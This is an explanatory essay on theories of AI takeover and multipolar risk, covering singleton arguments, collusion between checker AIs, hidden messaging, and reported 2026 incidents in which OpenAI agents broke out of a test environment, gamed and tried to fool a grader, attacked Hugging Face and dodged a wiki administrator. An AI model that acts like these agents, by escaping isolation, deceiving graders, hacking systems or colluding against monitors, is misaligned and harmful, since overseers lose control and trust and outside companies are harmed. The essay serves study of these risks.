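Beren leans weakly against the theory that a single AI will become dominant. Early theorists imagined an AI doubling its abilities within seconds or hours because computer chips are so fast. Today's AI models think far more slowly than the chips they run on, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months. Building data centres and power supplies takes longer still. Beren allows that an AI might learn to improve itself without retraining, as people do when they pick up a better way of thinking, and that this could be much faster.

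A leader would also have to use its advantage before its rivals caught up. Beren thinks a cyberattack would be the quickest way, since an AI inside a competitor's computers could delete or quietly corrupt the models stored there. Winning elections or buying up the world's computer chips would probably take too long if the competitor was only months behind.

A leader that failed to win quickly might still outgrow everyone else, especially if AIs avoid the internal quarrels that hold back large human organisations. Beren doubts this because weaker players in multiplayer strategy games usually band together against whoever is winning. The comparison is limited because these players can see the danger coming, while an AI might hide its strength.

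Security that stops a rogue AI from sabotaging its competitors would also stop a well-behaved AI from sabotaging a rogue one, so it would make a single dominant AI less likely, whether rogue or well-behaved.

By late 2026 there was some evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup.

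Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

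The acceleration METR estimates is the kind the theory predicts, but it is far from an explosion. If a company's doubling time fell from six months to three while a rival six months behind had yet to speed up, the company's advantage would grow from two times to four in half a year. For the gap to reach the millions, the doubling time would have to keep falling until it was close to a week.

### Unstated assumptions

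Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) object that writers on existential risk, the danger that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, seldom examine the assumptions behind their scenarios. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers. Many treated AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. AI appeared as an independent agent whose abilities kept growing, and almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics it depends on.

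The philosopher David Thorstad is one of the exceptions. He argues that explosive growth would run into physical limits on chips and a decline in how much each researcher discovers. Bareis and colleagues also suspect that precise-looking probabilities of disaster make guesses seem more authoritative than they are.

Parts of this criticism miss the strongest versions of the theory. An AI does not need to be conscious to pursue a goal, any more than a chess program does to win. Yudkowsky lists the conditions under which one AI would pull ahead and those under which it would not, and his "fizzle" allows for Thorstad's diminishing returns. Beren considers chips, electricity and training time. Bareis and colleagues searched only two academic journal databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and acknowledge that these do not cover every view in the field. Much of the theory appeared in books, technical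 reports and blog posts, which those databases mostly omit.

The objection that material limits would slow an AI down is harder to dismiss. In Yudkowsky's illustration of an intelligence explosion, the AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories, uses the proteins they make to build microscopic factories, and soon has faster computers, with every step working. A real AI would have to wait for deliveries, deal with failed experiments and avoid attracting attention. These delays might not save anyone, but they would give rivals time to catch up, and the theory of a single dominant AI holds only if they don't.

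### One rogue AI among many

A rogue AI might also appear in a world that already had many others of similar ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that "many, many AIs" are likely to stop the occasional bad one. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, which quotes him, proposes giving each AI limited powers and having them check each other, much as the branches of government do under the US Constitution. It also warns that belief in a coming singleton is dangerous, because a nuclear-armed state that expected a rival's AI to take over the world would have a reason to attack first, even if such an AI was impossible.

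Christiano has made a related argument, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. He argues that AIs working for people can do whatever a rogue AI does to gain power, so the side that starts with more resources should keep its advantage. This fails if attack is much easier than defence, as does Beren's argument that well-behaved AIs could contain a rogue. Christiano's argument could also fail if the defenders have to obey laws and wait for human approval while the rogue does not. If governments reacted to an escape by switching off every AI they could find, they would disable the defenders and might leave a hidden copy of the rogue running.

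Other AIs might not side with people against a rogue one. If most AIs are instances of one model, a flaw that makes one go rogue could affect the rest. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs no cleverer than people could be a threat if there were enough of them. It compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

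Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs with different goals could make peace without including humans. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they imagine two AIs agreeing to respect each other's property and seeing no reason to respect ours, just as people never respected the property of dodos. According to Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), Yudkowsky expects advanced AIs to strike deals that minimise conflict. Ideally, they would read each other's code and adopt shared goals, roughly as the two computers in *Colossus* do. Bayesian Investor doubts that it would go so smoothly, because an AI's values may not be written anywhere in its code, and an AI could lie about which code it is running.

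Other capable AIs might therefore defeat a lone rogue without making people any safer.

### The theory and the film version

The theory resembles *The Terminator* in having one actor that nobody can restrain, although Yudkowsky also counts a well-coordinated group of machines as one actor. In the theory, however, the AI is usually dangerous because it is indifferent rather than malicious. Yudkowsky says a rapid takeoff could turn out well if the AI had good goals.

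People also have much less chance of winning a fight under this theory than in most of the best-known films about a lone computer. An astronaut disconnects HAL, the *WarGames* computer gives up, and human rebels defeat Skynet, although the machine in *Colossus* stays in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no such fight once a superintelligence has the means to act without people. A machine that foresaw a war it might lose would avoid starting it, so there might be no army to fight and no obvious moment to begin resisting.

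People would have their best chance of stopping a superintelligence early on. Yudkowsky and Soares think a new one would probably need human help at first, according to The Spectator. The magazine also describes a 2002 experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and had two hours to talk a volunteer into letting it out. He had nothing of value to offer, yet at least two volunteers agreed. The experiment was tiny and a human played the AI, but it shows that someone whose only job is to keep a box closed can be talked into opening it.

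## Theories of many interacting AI systems

If no single AI pulls far ahead, people will live alongside many capable ones. Writers on AI call such a future "multipolar", and call a world with a singleton "unipolar". Theories about multipolar futures disagree on what the AIs would be (tools, companies or copied human minds) and on what would go wrong. In several of them, humanity loses control or dies out without any AI setting out to harm people.

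### General ability from many specialists

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could reach superintelligent ability without anyone building a superintelligent mind. He calls the alternative comprehensive AI services (CAIS), where each service is a system that does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing an engine. A society with a service for every task, including developing new services, would have all the abilities that people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI). In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler says the comprehensive range of services fills the role that generality has in AGI.

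Drexler's argument starts with how people make AI, through research and development tasks such as proposing a design, training it and testing it. AI can take over these tasks one at a time, and each step speeds up progress in AI technology. This is the feedback loop Good described, but it doesn't require a machine that rewrites itself. The improvement happens across many laboratories and tools, where people can inspect the intermediate steps. Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could be both superhuman and safe. A translation system may need to know about chemistry, sport and history, but it uses that knowledge only to translate text.

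Drexler saw many dangers in this world. Criminals could use the services too, and companies could offer ones that please people while harming them. Someone could use the design services to build a general, self-directed agent, which he thought likely unless others actively prevented it. Services that depend on each other might also begin to behave like an agent that nobody had designed. Seven years later, his forecast looks about half right. AI does a growing share of AI research, but the leading products are general models that can act as agents rather than collections of specialised services.

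In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) are mainly concerned with the possibility of an agent that nobody designed. They call it "patchwork AGI", a group of agents that can together do what a general intelligence could, although none of them is generally intelligent. In their small-scale example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. A coordinating agent asks one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and a third, which can run code, to analyse the trends, and then writes the summary itself.

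Cost would drive the growth of groups of AI agents. A business rarely needs the best model for every job, so there is a market for cheaper specialists. Shared communication standards allow agents from different companies to find each other and pass on work. The network will stay sparse if connecting an agent remains expensive, but it could grow faster than the safety measures around it if connecting becomes nearly free. General ability might even appear suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinating program, even if none of the specialists has improved.

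The danger is that a patchwork of AI agents could form without anyone noticing. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but a patchwork has no release date to prompt such tests. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and checking records of their interactions for clusters that persist. People could also be part of the patchwork, hired for small physical jobs while the agents set the goals.

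One of their premises was that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours, but the leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A single model might therefore become general before any patchwork does. Their cost argument still holds, because a company with a cheap specialist system that works has little reason to replace it.

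### Intelligence as a group achievement

Evans and colleagues think intelligence has always grown through groups, so a society of AIs would be nothing unusual. Primates became cleverer as their groups got larger, and language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. Writing and bureaucracy then let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing how they affected the wider economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents. An agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

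Some of the evidence from Evans and colleagues comes from single models. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write out their working before they answer, and this working often resembles several people proposing ideas and objecting to them. Evans and colleagues prompted and amplified this style to test its effect, and report that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. Models also became more conversational when their training rewarded only correct answers. Debate therefore seems to help a model reason. But a model that writes both sides of a debate differs greatly from a society, because the voices share the same weights, information and task.

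Groups might also make more discoveries than a lone superintelligence. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives the example of the long search for the cause of stomach ulcers. Most researchers blamed acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept working on bacteria anyway and turned out to be right. If everyone had weighed the evidence in the same way, they might all have dropped the idea. A group can also include both cautious and bold members, while a single researcher would find it difficult to be both at once. These benefits depend on the members being different, because a thousand copies of one model might all give up on the right answer at the same time.

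The network scientist Petter Holme is doubtful about collective superintelligence. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to Evans and colleagues, Holme points out that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent. Science seems to be getting less return on its effort, which suggests that adding more minds eventually stops helping. Nobody knows which tendency will be stronger in groups of AIs. Because commercial pressure could soon make AI groups very unlike human ones, Holme would prefer people to stop arguing from human society at all, while admitting to having just done so.

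Holme also distrusts predictions of imminent breakthroughs from people with a stake in them. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas all belong to a Google research team, which is a reason to check their evidence carefully but does not show that they are wrong.

Holme's doubts matter more for the hopes about AI societies than for the fears, because a group can be dangerous without being brilliant, as the imaginary grid swarm showed.

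### Competition without a culprit

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes one multipolar future in unusual detail. In it, engineers scan human brains finely enough to run them as software, creating what Hanson calls "ems", short for emulations. An em can do the job of the person it came from, and an employer who needs more workers can copy it. Employers keep copying the best ems until wages fall to about the cost of running the computers. Ordinary people cannot live on that, so they depend on investments, pensions or charity. Hanson expected this economy to double in size roughly every month, compared with well over a decade for today's economy.

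Ems have human minds, so this is hardly a theory of rogue AI, and brain emulation is far behind other kinds of AI. But any worker that employers can copy cheaply, including an AI agent, could affect wages in the same way. People would lose their place in the economy because they cost more than the new workers, whatever those workers thought of them.

Competition has a deadlier outcome in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In his central story, about a "production web", companies adopt software that helps managers and then replaces them, and any company that refuses falls behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster than regulators can follow. They also supply people with cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that they are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that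 something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks keep up by automating themselves. He calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" because it continues no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the wanderer catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away. Similarly, shutting down or fixing one company's AI might achieve little, because a competitor would take its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align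 each system.

The retellings illustrate this idea but cannot prove it, since Critch chose all the endings. Besides competition, the story also depends on the companies' software having aims that nobody wrote down and that turn out to conflict with human survival. If the software faithfully served its owners, they would have a strong reason to change course, because they need air and water too. They might still fail to agree on how, as fishing fleets have often failed to agree on quotas before the fish ran out.

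Even less has to go wrong in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through human minds. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. Losing influence in one area also leads to losing it in others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can ignore its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues do. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence this way, without any sudden takeover.

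This argument extends the idea of passive loss of control from individual decisions to a whole civilisation. It is plausible, but economic usefulness is not the only source of influence. Pensioners do little paid work, and politicians in democracies still compete for their votes. It is hard to say whether that would continue if almost nobody worked, because no democracy has been in that position.

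### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The stories so far involve whole economies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by 44 researchers, starts with smaller failures that people can already study. Besides miscoordination and collusion, it describes conflict, in which agents with different goals miss an available outcome that would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off.

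An experiment on simulated driving demonstrated miscoordination. Researchers trained one language model on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. When the two had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in only two. Each specialised model followed its own rule correctly, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

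Hammond and colleagues cite the GovSim experiment as an example of conflict between AI agents. In it, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the fifteen models tested, even the most advanced sustained the resource only 54% of the time. If one agent took too much, others often took more in response. Making every agent loyal to its owner would not necessarily solve this, because the owners' interests may clash.

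One example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing software in 2017. Where two stations competed, the software raised profit margins by 28%. The programs probably learned to avoid undercutting each other, which they could do without being told to and without exchanging messages.

A standard puzzle from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma, shows how this can work. Suppose that two pricing programs each choose a high or a low price every day:

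| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Charge high | 3 | 0 |
| Charge low | 5 | 1 |

The numbers are the profits of the program choosing the row. If the programs set prices only once, each does better by charging the low price, whatever the other does. So both charge the low price and earn 1 each, and drivers get cheap petrol.

The calculation changes if the two programs meet every day. Suppose each program charges a high price until the other undercuts it, and then charges a low price forever. Let w be the weight a program gives to the next day's profit compared with today's. w can also stand for the chance that there will be a next day.

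- Always charging high earns 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which equals 3/(1 − w).
- Undercutting today earns 5 + w + w² + …, which equals 5 + w/(1 − w).

Charging high is at least as good as undercutting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2. At w = 1/2, both choices are worth 6. At w = 0.9, charging high is worth 30 and undercutting only 14. Programs that keep prices high are cooperating with each other, and drivers pay more as a result.

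This shows that collusion can last once it starts, but not that it will start. Charging low prices every day is also stable, because neither program gains by being the only one to raise its price. However, Hammond and colleagues cite simulations in which independent learning programs arrived at high prices on their own.

The same calculation applies when two AIs are supposed to inspect each other's work and would both benefit from overlooking faults. Drexler argues that designers can make such collusion difficult. Collusion is harder to sustain when many participants have different roles, when a single honest participant can expose the rest, and when participants meet only once and cannot see what the others do. He suggests using copies with no memory of earlier cases, which pushes w in the example towards zero.

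Resetting memories might not prevent collusion if the inspectors are copies of one model. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice could reason that cooperating will earn it 3 and cheating only 1. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but an AI that accepted it could collude even in a single meeting.

AIs might also communicate in secret. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model hid a message in ordinary text for another to find, while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4, released in 2023, succeeded 26% of the time. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and the much older GPT-2 could not do it. These models are too old for us to infer much about current ones from the percentages, but the later models did better without any special training in hiding messages.

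### One model as a whole company

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, combines the image of a single mind with that of an AI society. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs do more and more of its research. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running about 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a person. The copies form a "corporation within a corporation".

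Agent-4 works as an organisation, with copies that divide up the research and pass results to each other, but its goals are those of a single actor. The copies have the same weights and the same goals, which are not the ones OpenBrain intended, and they plan to make the next model loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Someone who looked only at the division of labour would miss this common plan.

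In the story, a copy of an older model, Agent-3, helps to catch Agent-4 by reporting suspicious activity to the company's staff.

Kokotajlo and colleagues had to assume that the copies would stay united, although OpenAI's agents interfered with each other in July 2026. Copies could also start out divided by separate tasks and then discover a goal that suits them all.

### Which theories need a hostile AI

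Most of these theories do not need an AI that turns on people, and some do not even need a misaligned one.

| Theory | What goes wrong | Do AIs turn on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's AI services | People misuse services, or connected services start to act as one agent | Only if someone builds a dangerous agent or one emerges |
| Hanson's ems | Human labour loses its value | No |
| Critch's production web | Automated companies use up what people need to live | They are misaligned, but need no hostility |
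| Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop depending on people | No |
| Hammond and colleagues' miscoordination and conflict | Agents get in each other's way or fight over resources | No |
| Hammond and colleagues' collusion | Agents cooperate at someone else's expense | Sometimes; pricing programs need no such intention |
| Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork AGI | A group becomes generally intelligent without anyone noticing | Possibly, if the group acquires harmful goals |
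| Evans and colleagues' agent societies | AIs outgrow the institutions meant to govern them | No |
| *AI 2027* | Copies of a misaligned model conspire against their makers | Yes |

Only *AI 2027* has a conspiracy like those in *R.U.R.* or *Battlestar Galactica*. In the others, looking for a rebellious AI could distract people from the real problem. For example, testing the two driving models for hostility would not have revealed that they would block an ambulance.

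AI systems could cause a catastrophe without being hostile. In Critch's production web scenario everyone dies, while a group of openly hostile agents might achieve very little. Harm without hostility can also be harder to prevent, because a company can withdraw a model that attacks people, but withdrawing a way of doing business on which millions of people depend is much harder.

### Whether many AIs are safer than one

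People who prefer a world of many AIs mostly hope that the AIs will check each other. Evans and colleagues want "institutional alignment", in which safety depends on roles and rules as well as on each AI's values. A court can function with different judges because everyone knows what a judge is supposed to do. A labour ministry's AI could examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could examine the ministry's. Otherwise, they think, officials would have to use spreadsheets to try to catch AI trading systems that collude.

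Tomašev and colleagues add that many agents may be easier to govern than one AGI, because people can observe and regulate dealings between agents more easily than they can inspect the internal reasoning of a single system. They propose a market in which every agent has an identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on risky work, an agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. The market would be separate from the open internet except for controlled connections. They acknowledge that these connections make the market useful but are also possible ways out of it.

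Having many AIs could also leave more room to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that humanity would not survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence. If abilities are spread over many weaker systems, some failures should be small enough to survive. In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon raised their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million, which did no harm and taught sellers to set limits. In May 2010 automated trading contributed to a "flash crash", in which American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators responded with automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. Tomašev and colleagues want similar circuit breakers for AI agents, to slow suspicious activity and stop it if necessary.

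A multipolar world may still fail catastrophically. Critch imagines a "flash war", in which two countries set their systems to retaliate automatically and a false alarm in one system kills everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, describes the risks of having many powerful AIs and of having only one under central control. If there are many, more people could obtain the means to make biological weapons or launch devastating cyberattacks, and any of the AIs might attempt a takeover. A single fault in a centralised AI could bring down everything, ruthless people would compete to run it, and its values might become permanent. The essay also argues that a large community of users would find flaws that one company's testers miss. It suggests that many AIs may be the lesser evil but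 does not estimate how likely any of these dangers is.

The value of using several checkers depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose that ten AIs inspect a piece of software and each misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given fault is 0.1 to the power of ten, or one in ten billion. If they share a flaw that makes them miss the same faults, up to 10% of all faults could get past all ten, as many as a single checker would miss.

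The calculation fails if the checkers share even a small flaw. If 1% of faults fall into a blind spot common to all ten, the group will miss at least one fault in a hundred, which is a hundred million times the rate for independent checkers. Adding another thousand checkers with the same blind spot would not lower that minimum. Two checkers whose mistakes were independent would do about as well as these ten.

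When similar agents all fail together, the people in charge might not notice anything wrong. The Australian research organisation Gradient Institute explains that the agents seem to have confirmed each other's work, because each is confident, they all agree and none raises an alarm. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the same problem in their own proposal, which relies on several layers of defence failing largely independently. Using models from different companies should help, but these models learn from much of the same text and may share some blind spots.

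Competition might also erode good values. Suppose careless AI companies control a tenth of the market and grow by 10% a month, while careful ones control the rest and grow by 8% because they spend money on safety. The careless companies would control half the market after ten years, without persuading anyone that safety is unimportant. Tomašev and colleagues worry about a similar race to the bottom among agents, since safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive. They propose safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. The extra money could offset the disadvantage of safety checks, provided customers can tell good certificates from bad ones and care enough to pay.

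Competition can favour cooperation. Groups whose members trust each other often beat groups whose members cheat, which may be one reason people evolved to be kind and to punish cheats. AIs that deal with each other repeatedly and remember who broke a promise could develop similar habits. But cooperation usually lasts because each side can offer something or retaliate, so AIs could become very good at cooperating with each other and still leave out people who could do neither.

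Several theories include a bargain between AI systems. In one of Critch's stories, three automated organisations that are covering the planet with factories divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a war. The deal is sensible from their point of view, but humans die out as the factories spread. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs negotiate what looks like a peace treaty between their countries. They use it to create a joint successor that serves the AIs' interests and later kills nearly everyone. Much as in *Colossus*, two AIs whose rivalry might have protected people are replaced by a singleton.

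Optimists can reply that human societies also contain many rival powers, most of which manage to live together. But the societies and ecosystems we see today are the ones that lasted. After the brown tree snake reached Guam in the mid-twentieth century, it wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, and the forest has settled into a new balance without them. A world of many AIs might likewise settle into a balance that excludes people.

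The strongest case for having many AIs depends on the AIs being different enough to catch each other's mistakes, and on people keeping enough power to be worth including in a bargain. Cost makes the first condition harder to meet. Training a leading model is very expensive, while running another copy is comparatively cheap, so a company that wants ten checkers will be tempted to use ten copies of the model it already has.

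## AI agents observed working together in 2026

Before 2026, theories about societies of AIs were based on little more than small experiments and simple programs such as pricing software. In 2026, researchers could study thousands of AI agents at once, on a social network built for agents and on message boards that OpenAI's agents improvised. The social network looked like a society but contained little real interaction. OpenAI intended its agents to work alone, yet they divided up work, made rules and broke into another company's systems.

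### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents may post, opened in late January 2026. Its developer, Matt Schlicht, had AI agents write the code. He built the site mainly for OpenClaw agents, open-source assistants that run on their owners' devices and do chores such as managing email. *Why AI Doesn’t Need A ‘Mind’ To Matter* (Bariach, 2026) reports that over a million agents registered within days. They complained about "their humans", wrote creeds for a "Church of Molt" and posted manifestos for and against humanity. Forbes called the site "The Birth of a Machine Society".

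Far fewer agents posted than registered. The widely repeated figures on how little they interacted come from *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days. In that time, 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Nearly 95% of posts received a comment, usually within half a minute, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of messages, and seven texts, some of them advertising a cryptocurrency, made up 16%. When one agent replied to another, the other had ever replied to it in only about 20% of cases, compared with 30–70% on some human networks.

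Holtz also found that 68% of distinct messages contained a word related to identity. This probably overstates how much the agents wrote about themselves, because the word list included "think", "feel" and "being". The shares of messages that mentioned consciousness (about 6%) or used the phrase "my human" (9%) are more telling.

More than half of the posts in Holtz's data date from 30 January, the day the site became famous. Conversation did not deepen as the novelty wore off. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments by 8 February, when 81% of posts had at least one comment. It found no agents that stayed at the centre of the network. *Form Without Function*, published in April 2026, used a larger dataset, in which only 40% of posts had a comment and 91% of authors never commented under their own posts.

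*Form Without Function* also treats very fast comments, and comments that share few words with the post, as signs of automatic responses. Neither is conclusive, since a relevant reply need not repeat a post's words and a language model can read and answer a post in seconds. Post authors' failure to return to their threads is better evidence that few conversations took place. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) also supports this conclusion, finding that Moltbook accounts were more likely than Reddit accounts to comment to several others who never answered.

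Nobody knows how much of this the agents did on their own. Owners configured their agents, and a security researcher found that the site could not distinguish agents from people running scripts. A Wired journalist joined by posing as an agent and reported that the most successful post was about an agent's anxiety over mortality. The Church of Molt is therefore weak evidence that AI agents invent religions when left alone. People may also have posted much of the spam, which could have made the agents look less sociable than they were.

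Moltbook's agents had little reason to talk to each other, because they worked for different owners and few would have needed another agent's help to finish a job.

### The message boards at OpenAI

On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training received a spreadsheet task that it could not complete because it needed online files and had no internet access. While looking for a workaround, it happened to leave a file in a store of software that many agents shared. Four days later, an agent missing a different file left a note there asking others to upload it. According to OpenAI, more agents began finding such notes on 13 May and adding their own, and the store became a message board.

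An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June a security alert again led staff to the board, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. OpenAI cleared the board and fixed the weakness that agents had been exploiting, but two days later the agents had built another board by a different method (Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026)).

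The most detailed account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, intending to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found the new board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

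The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they expected a grader to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they tried to fool the grader. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked.

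As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's grader never read the records that the agents feared it would check. The agents could apparently have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had, so they did not need the break-in even to cheat.

"Wanted" and "expected" here are shorthand for what the agents wrote in their reasoning as they worked. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Axios that it is extremely hard to describe the incident without such human terms (Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*).

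On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details on the internet and posted them to the board. The next morning the same agent found a way to make the company's servers reveal private data, and hundreds of others left their own work to help. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. Around 01:30 on 12 July many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the break-in until 20 July.

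### Jobs, rules and handovers

An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board on 8 July with a request for help. The next morning, a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget introduced itself as PHASEONE[big]. The older agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. PHASEONE[big] then gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

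Some agents looked for others that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent concluded "Sacrifice rational" after others urged it to go ahead, even though it still had a very large budget.

About 95% of the attackers were instances of one research model, and most of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards. The agents differed mainly in their tasks, their remaining budgets and what they had already found, whereas people in a company usually specialise because they have different skills. PHASEONE[big] could coordinate other agents but could not force them to obey, so the group still fits the description of a swarm.

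The agents developed rules for sharing equipment. They used "HOLD" to tell others to leave something alone, "VETO" to object, and "owner" for the agent responsible for a job. In one case an owner had gone silent, so a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Agents also ignored holds and overwrote each other's work.

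The group enforced an odd moral limit during the attack on Hugging Face. When one agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the message as manipulation of a real person. The first agent complied, but the attack continued.

Instances of one model may hit on the same idea independently, so similar behaviour does not prove that agents learned from each other. Two agents, for example, separately created personal mailboxes on the board. The earlier mailbox never received a message. But some hours after the second appeared, another agent looked at a mailbox of the same kind and wrote that it would use "this new convention". Wijk and colleagues could thus see a habit spread by imitation. Signed messages also spread. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published a way to prove their identity.

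Later agents also used what earlier ones had left behind. A later group found the board after 13 July and adopted the signatures. On 19 July, agents running a different model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain control of the software store. Training may also have preserved the habit of looking for such boards. According to OpenAI, the research model was in training while the early boards existed, and its training had rewarded the use of improvised channels. Deleting the board's messages on 6 July could not undo that training.

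### The German wiki

Another group of agents used DSEWiki, a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. After the Hugging Face attack, four independent researchers, one of whom co-wrote *AI 2027*, searched the internet for traces of AI agents and published their findings on collusion.wiki. They counted about 18,000 posts across several sites, nearly all on DSEWiki, under more than 3,700 names. The number of agents could be different, since one agent may have used several names.

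These agents had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by looking up facts online. They had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for a later one. Many received questions that other agents had already answered, so they could save time by sharing answers. OpenAI had allowed them to read the web but not to write on it.

AI agents began posting lists of links on DSEWiki on 24 May 2026. On 16 June they started messaging each other in large numbers, and over the following week they made about 13,000 edits. The wiki's administrator mistook the pages for spam and deleted about 100 a day, while the agents created about 400 (Gulf News, *Researchers say thousands of AI agents turned an obscure German wiki*). On 19 June an agent noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and backup copies appeared under names beginning with "ZZZ"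 (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). Visitors from OpenAI's network arrived on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day, apart from a brief return on 1–2 July.

OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, the day after the researchers and Reuters made it public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company had treated it as a research matter rather than a security incident. A security researcher told Reuters that some of the agents' behaviour amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed.

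The wiki agents were probably not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They had permission to browse the web, whereas the attackers had to break out of a closed test environment (Fortune, 2026). Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that most of these finds are small and many are unconfirmed.

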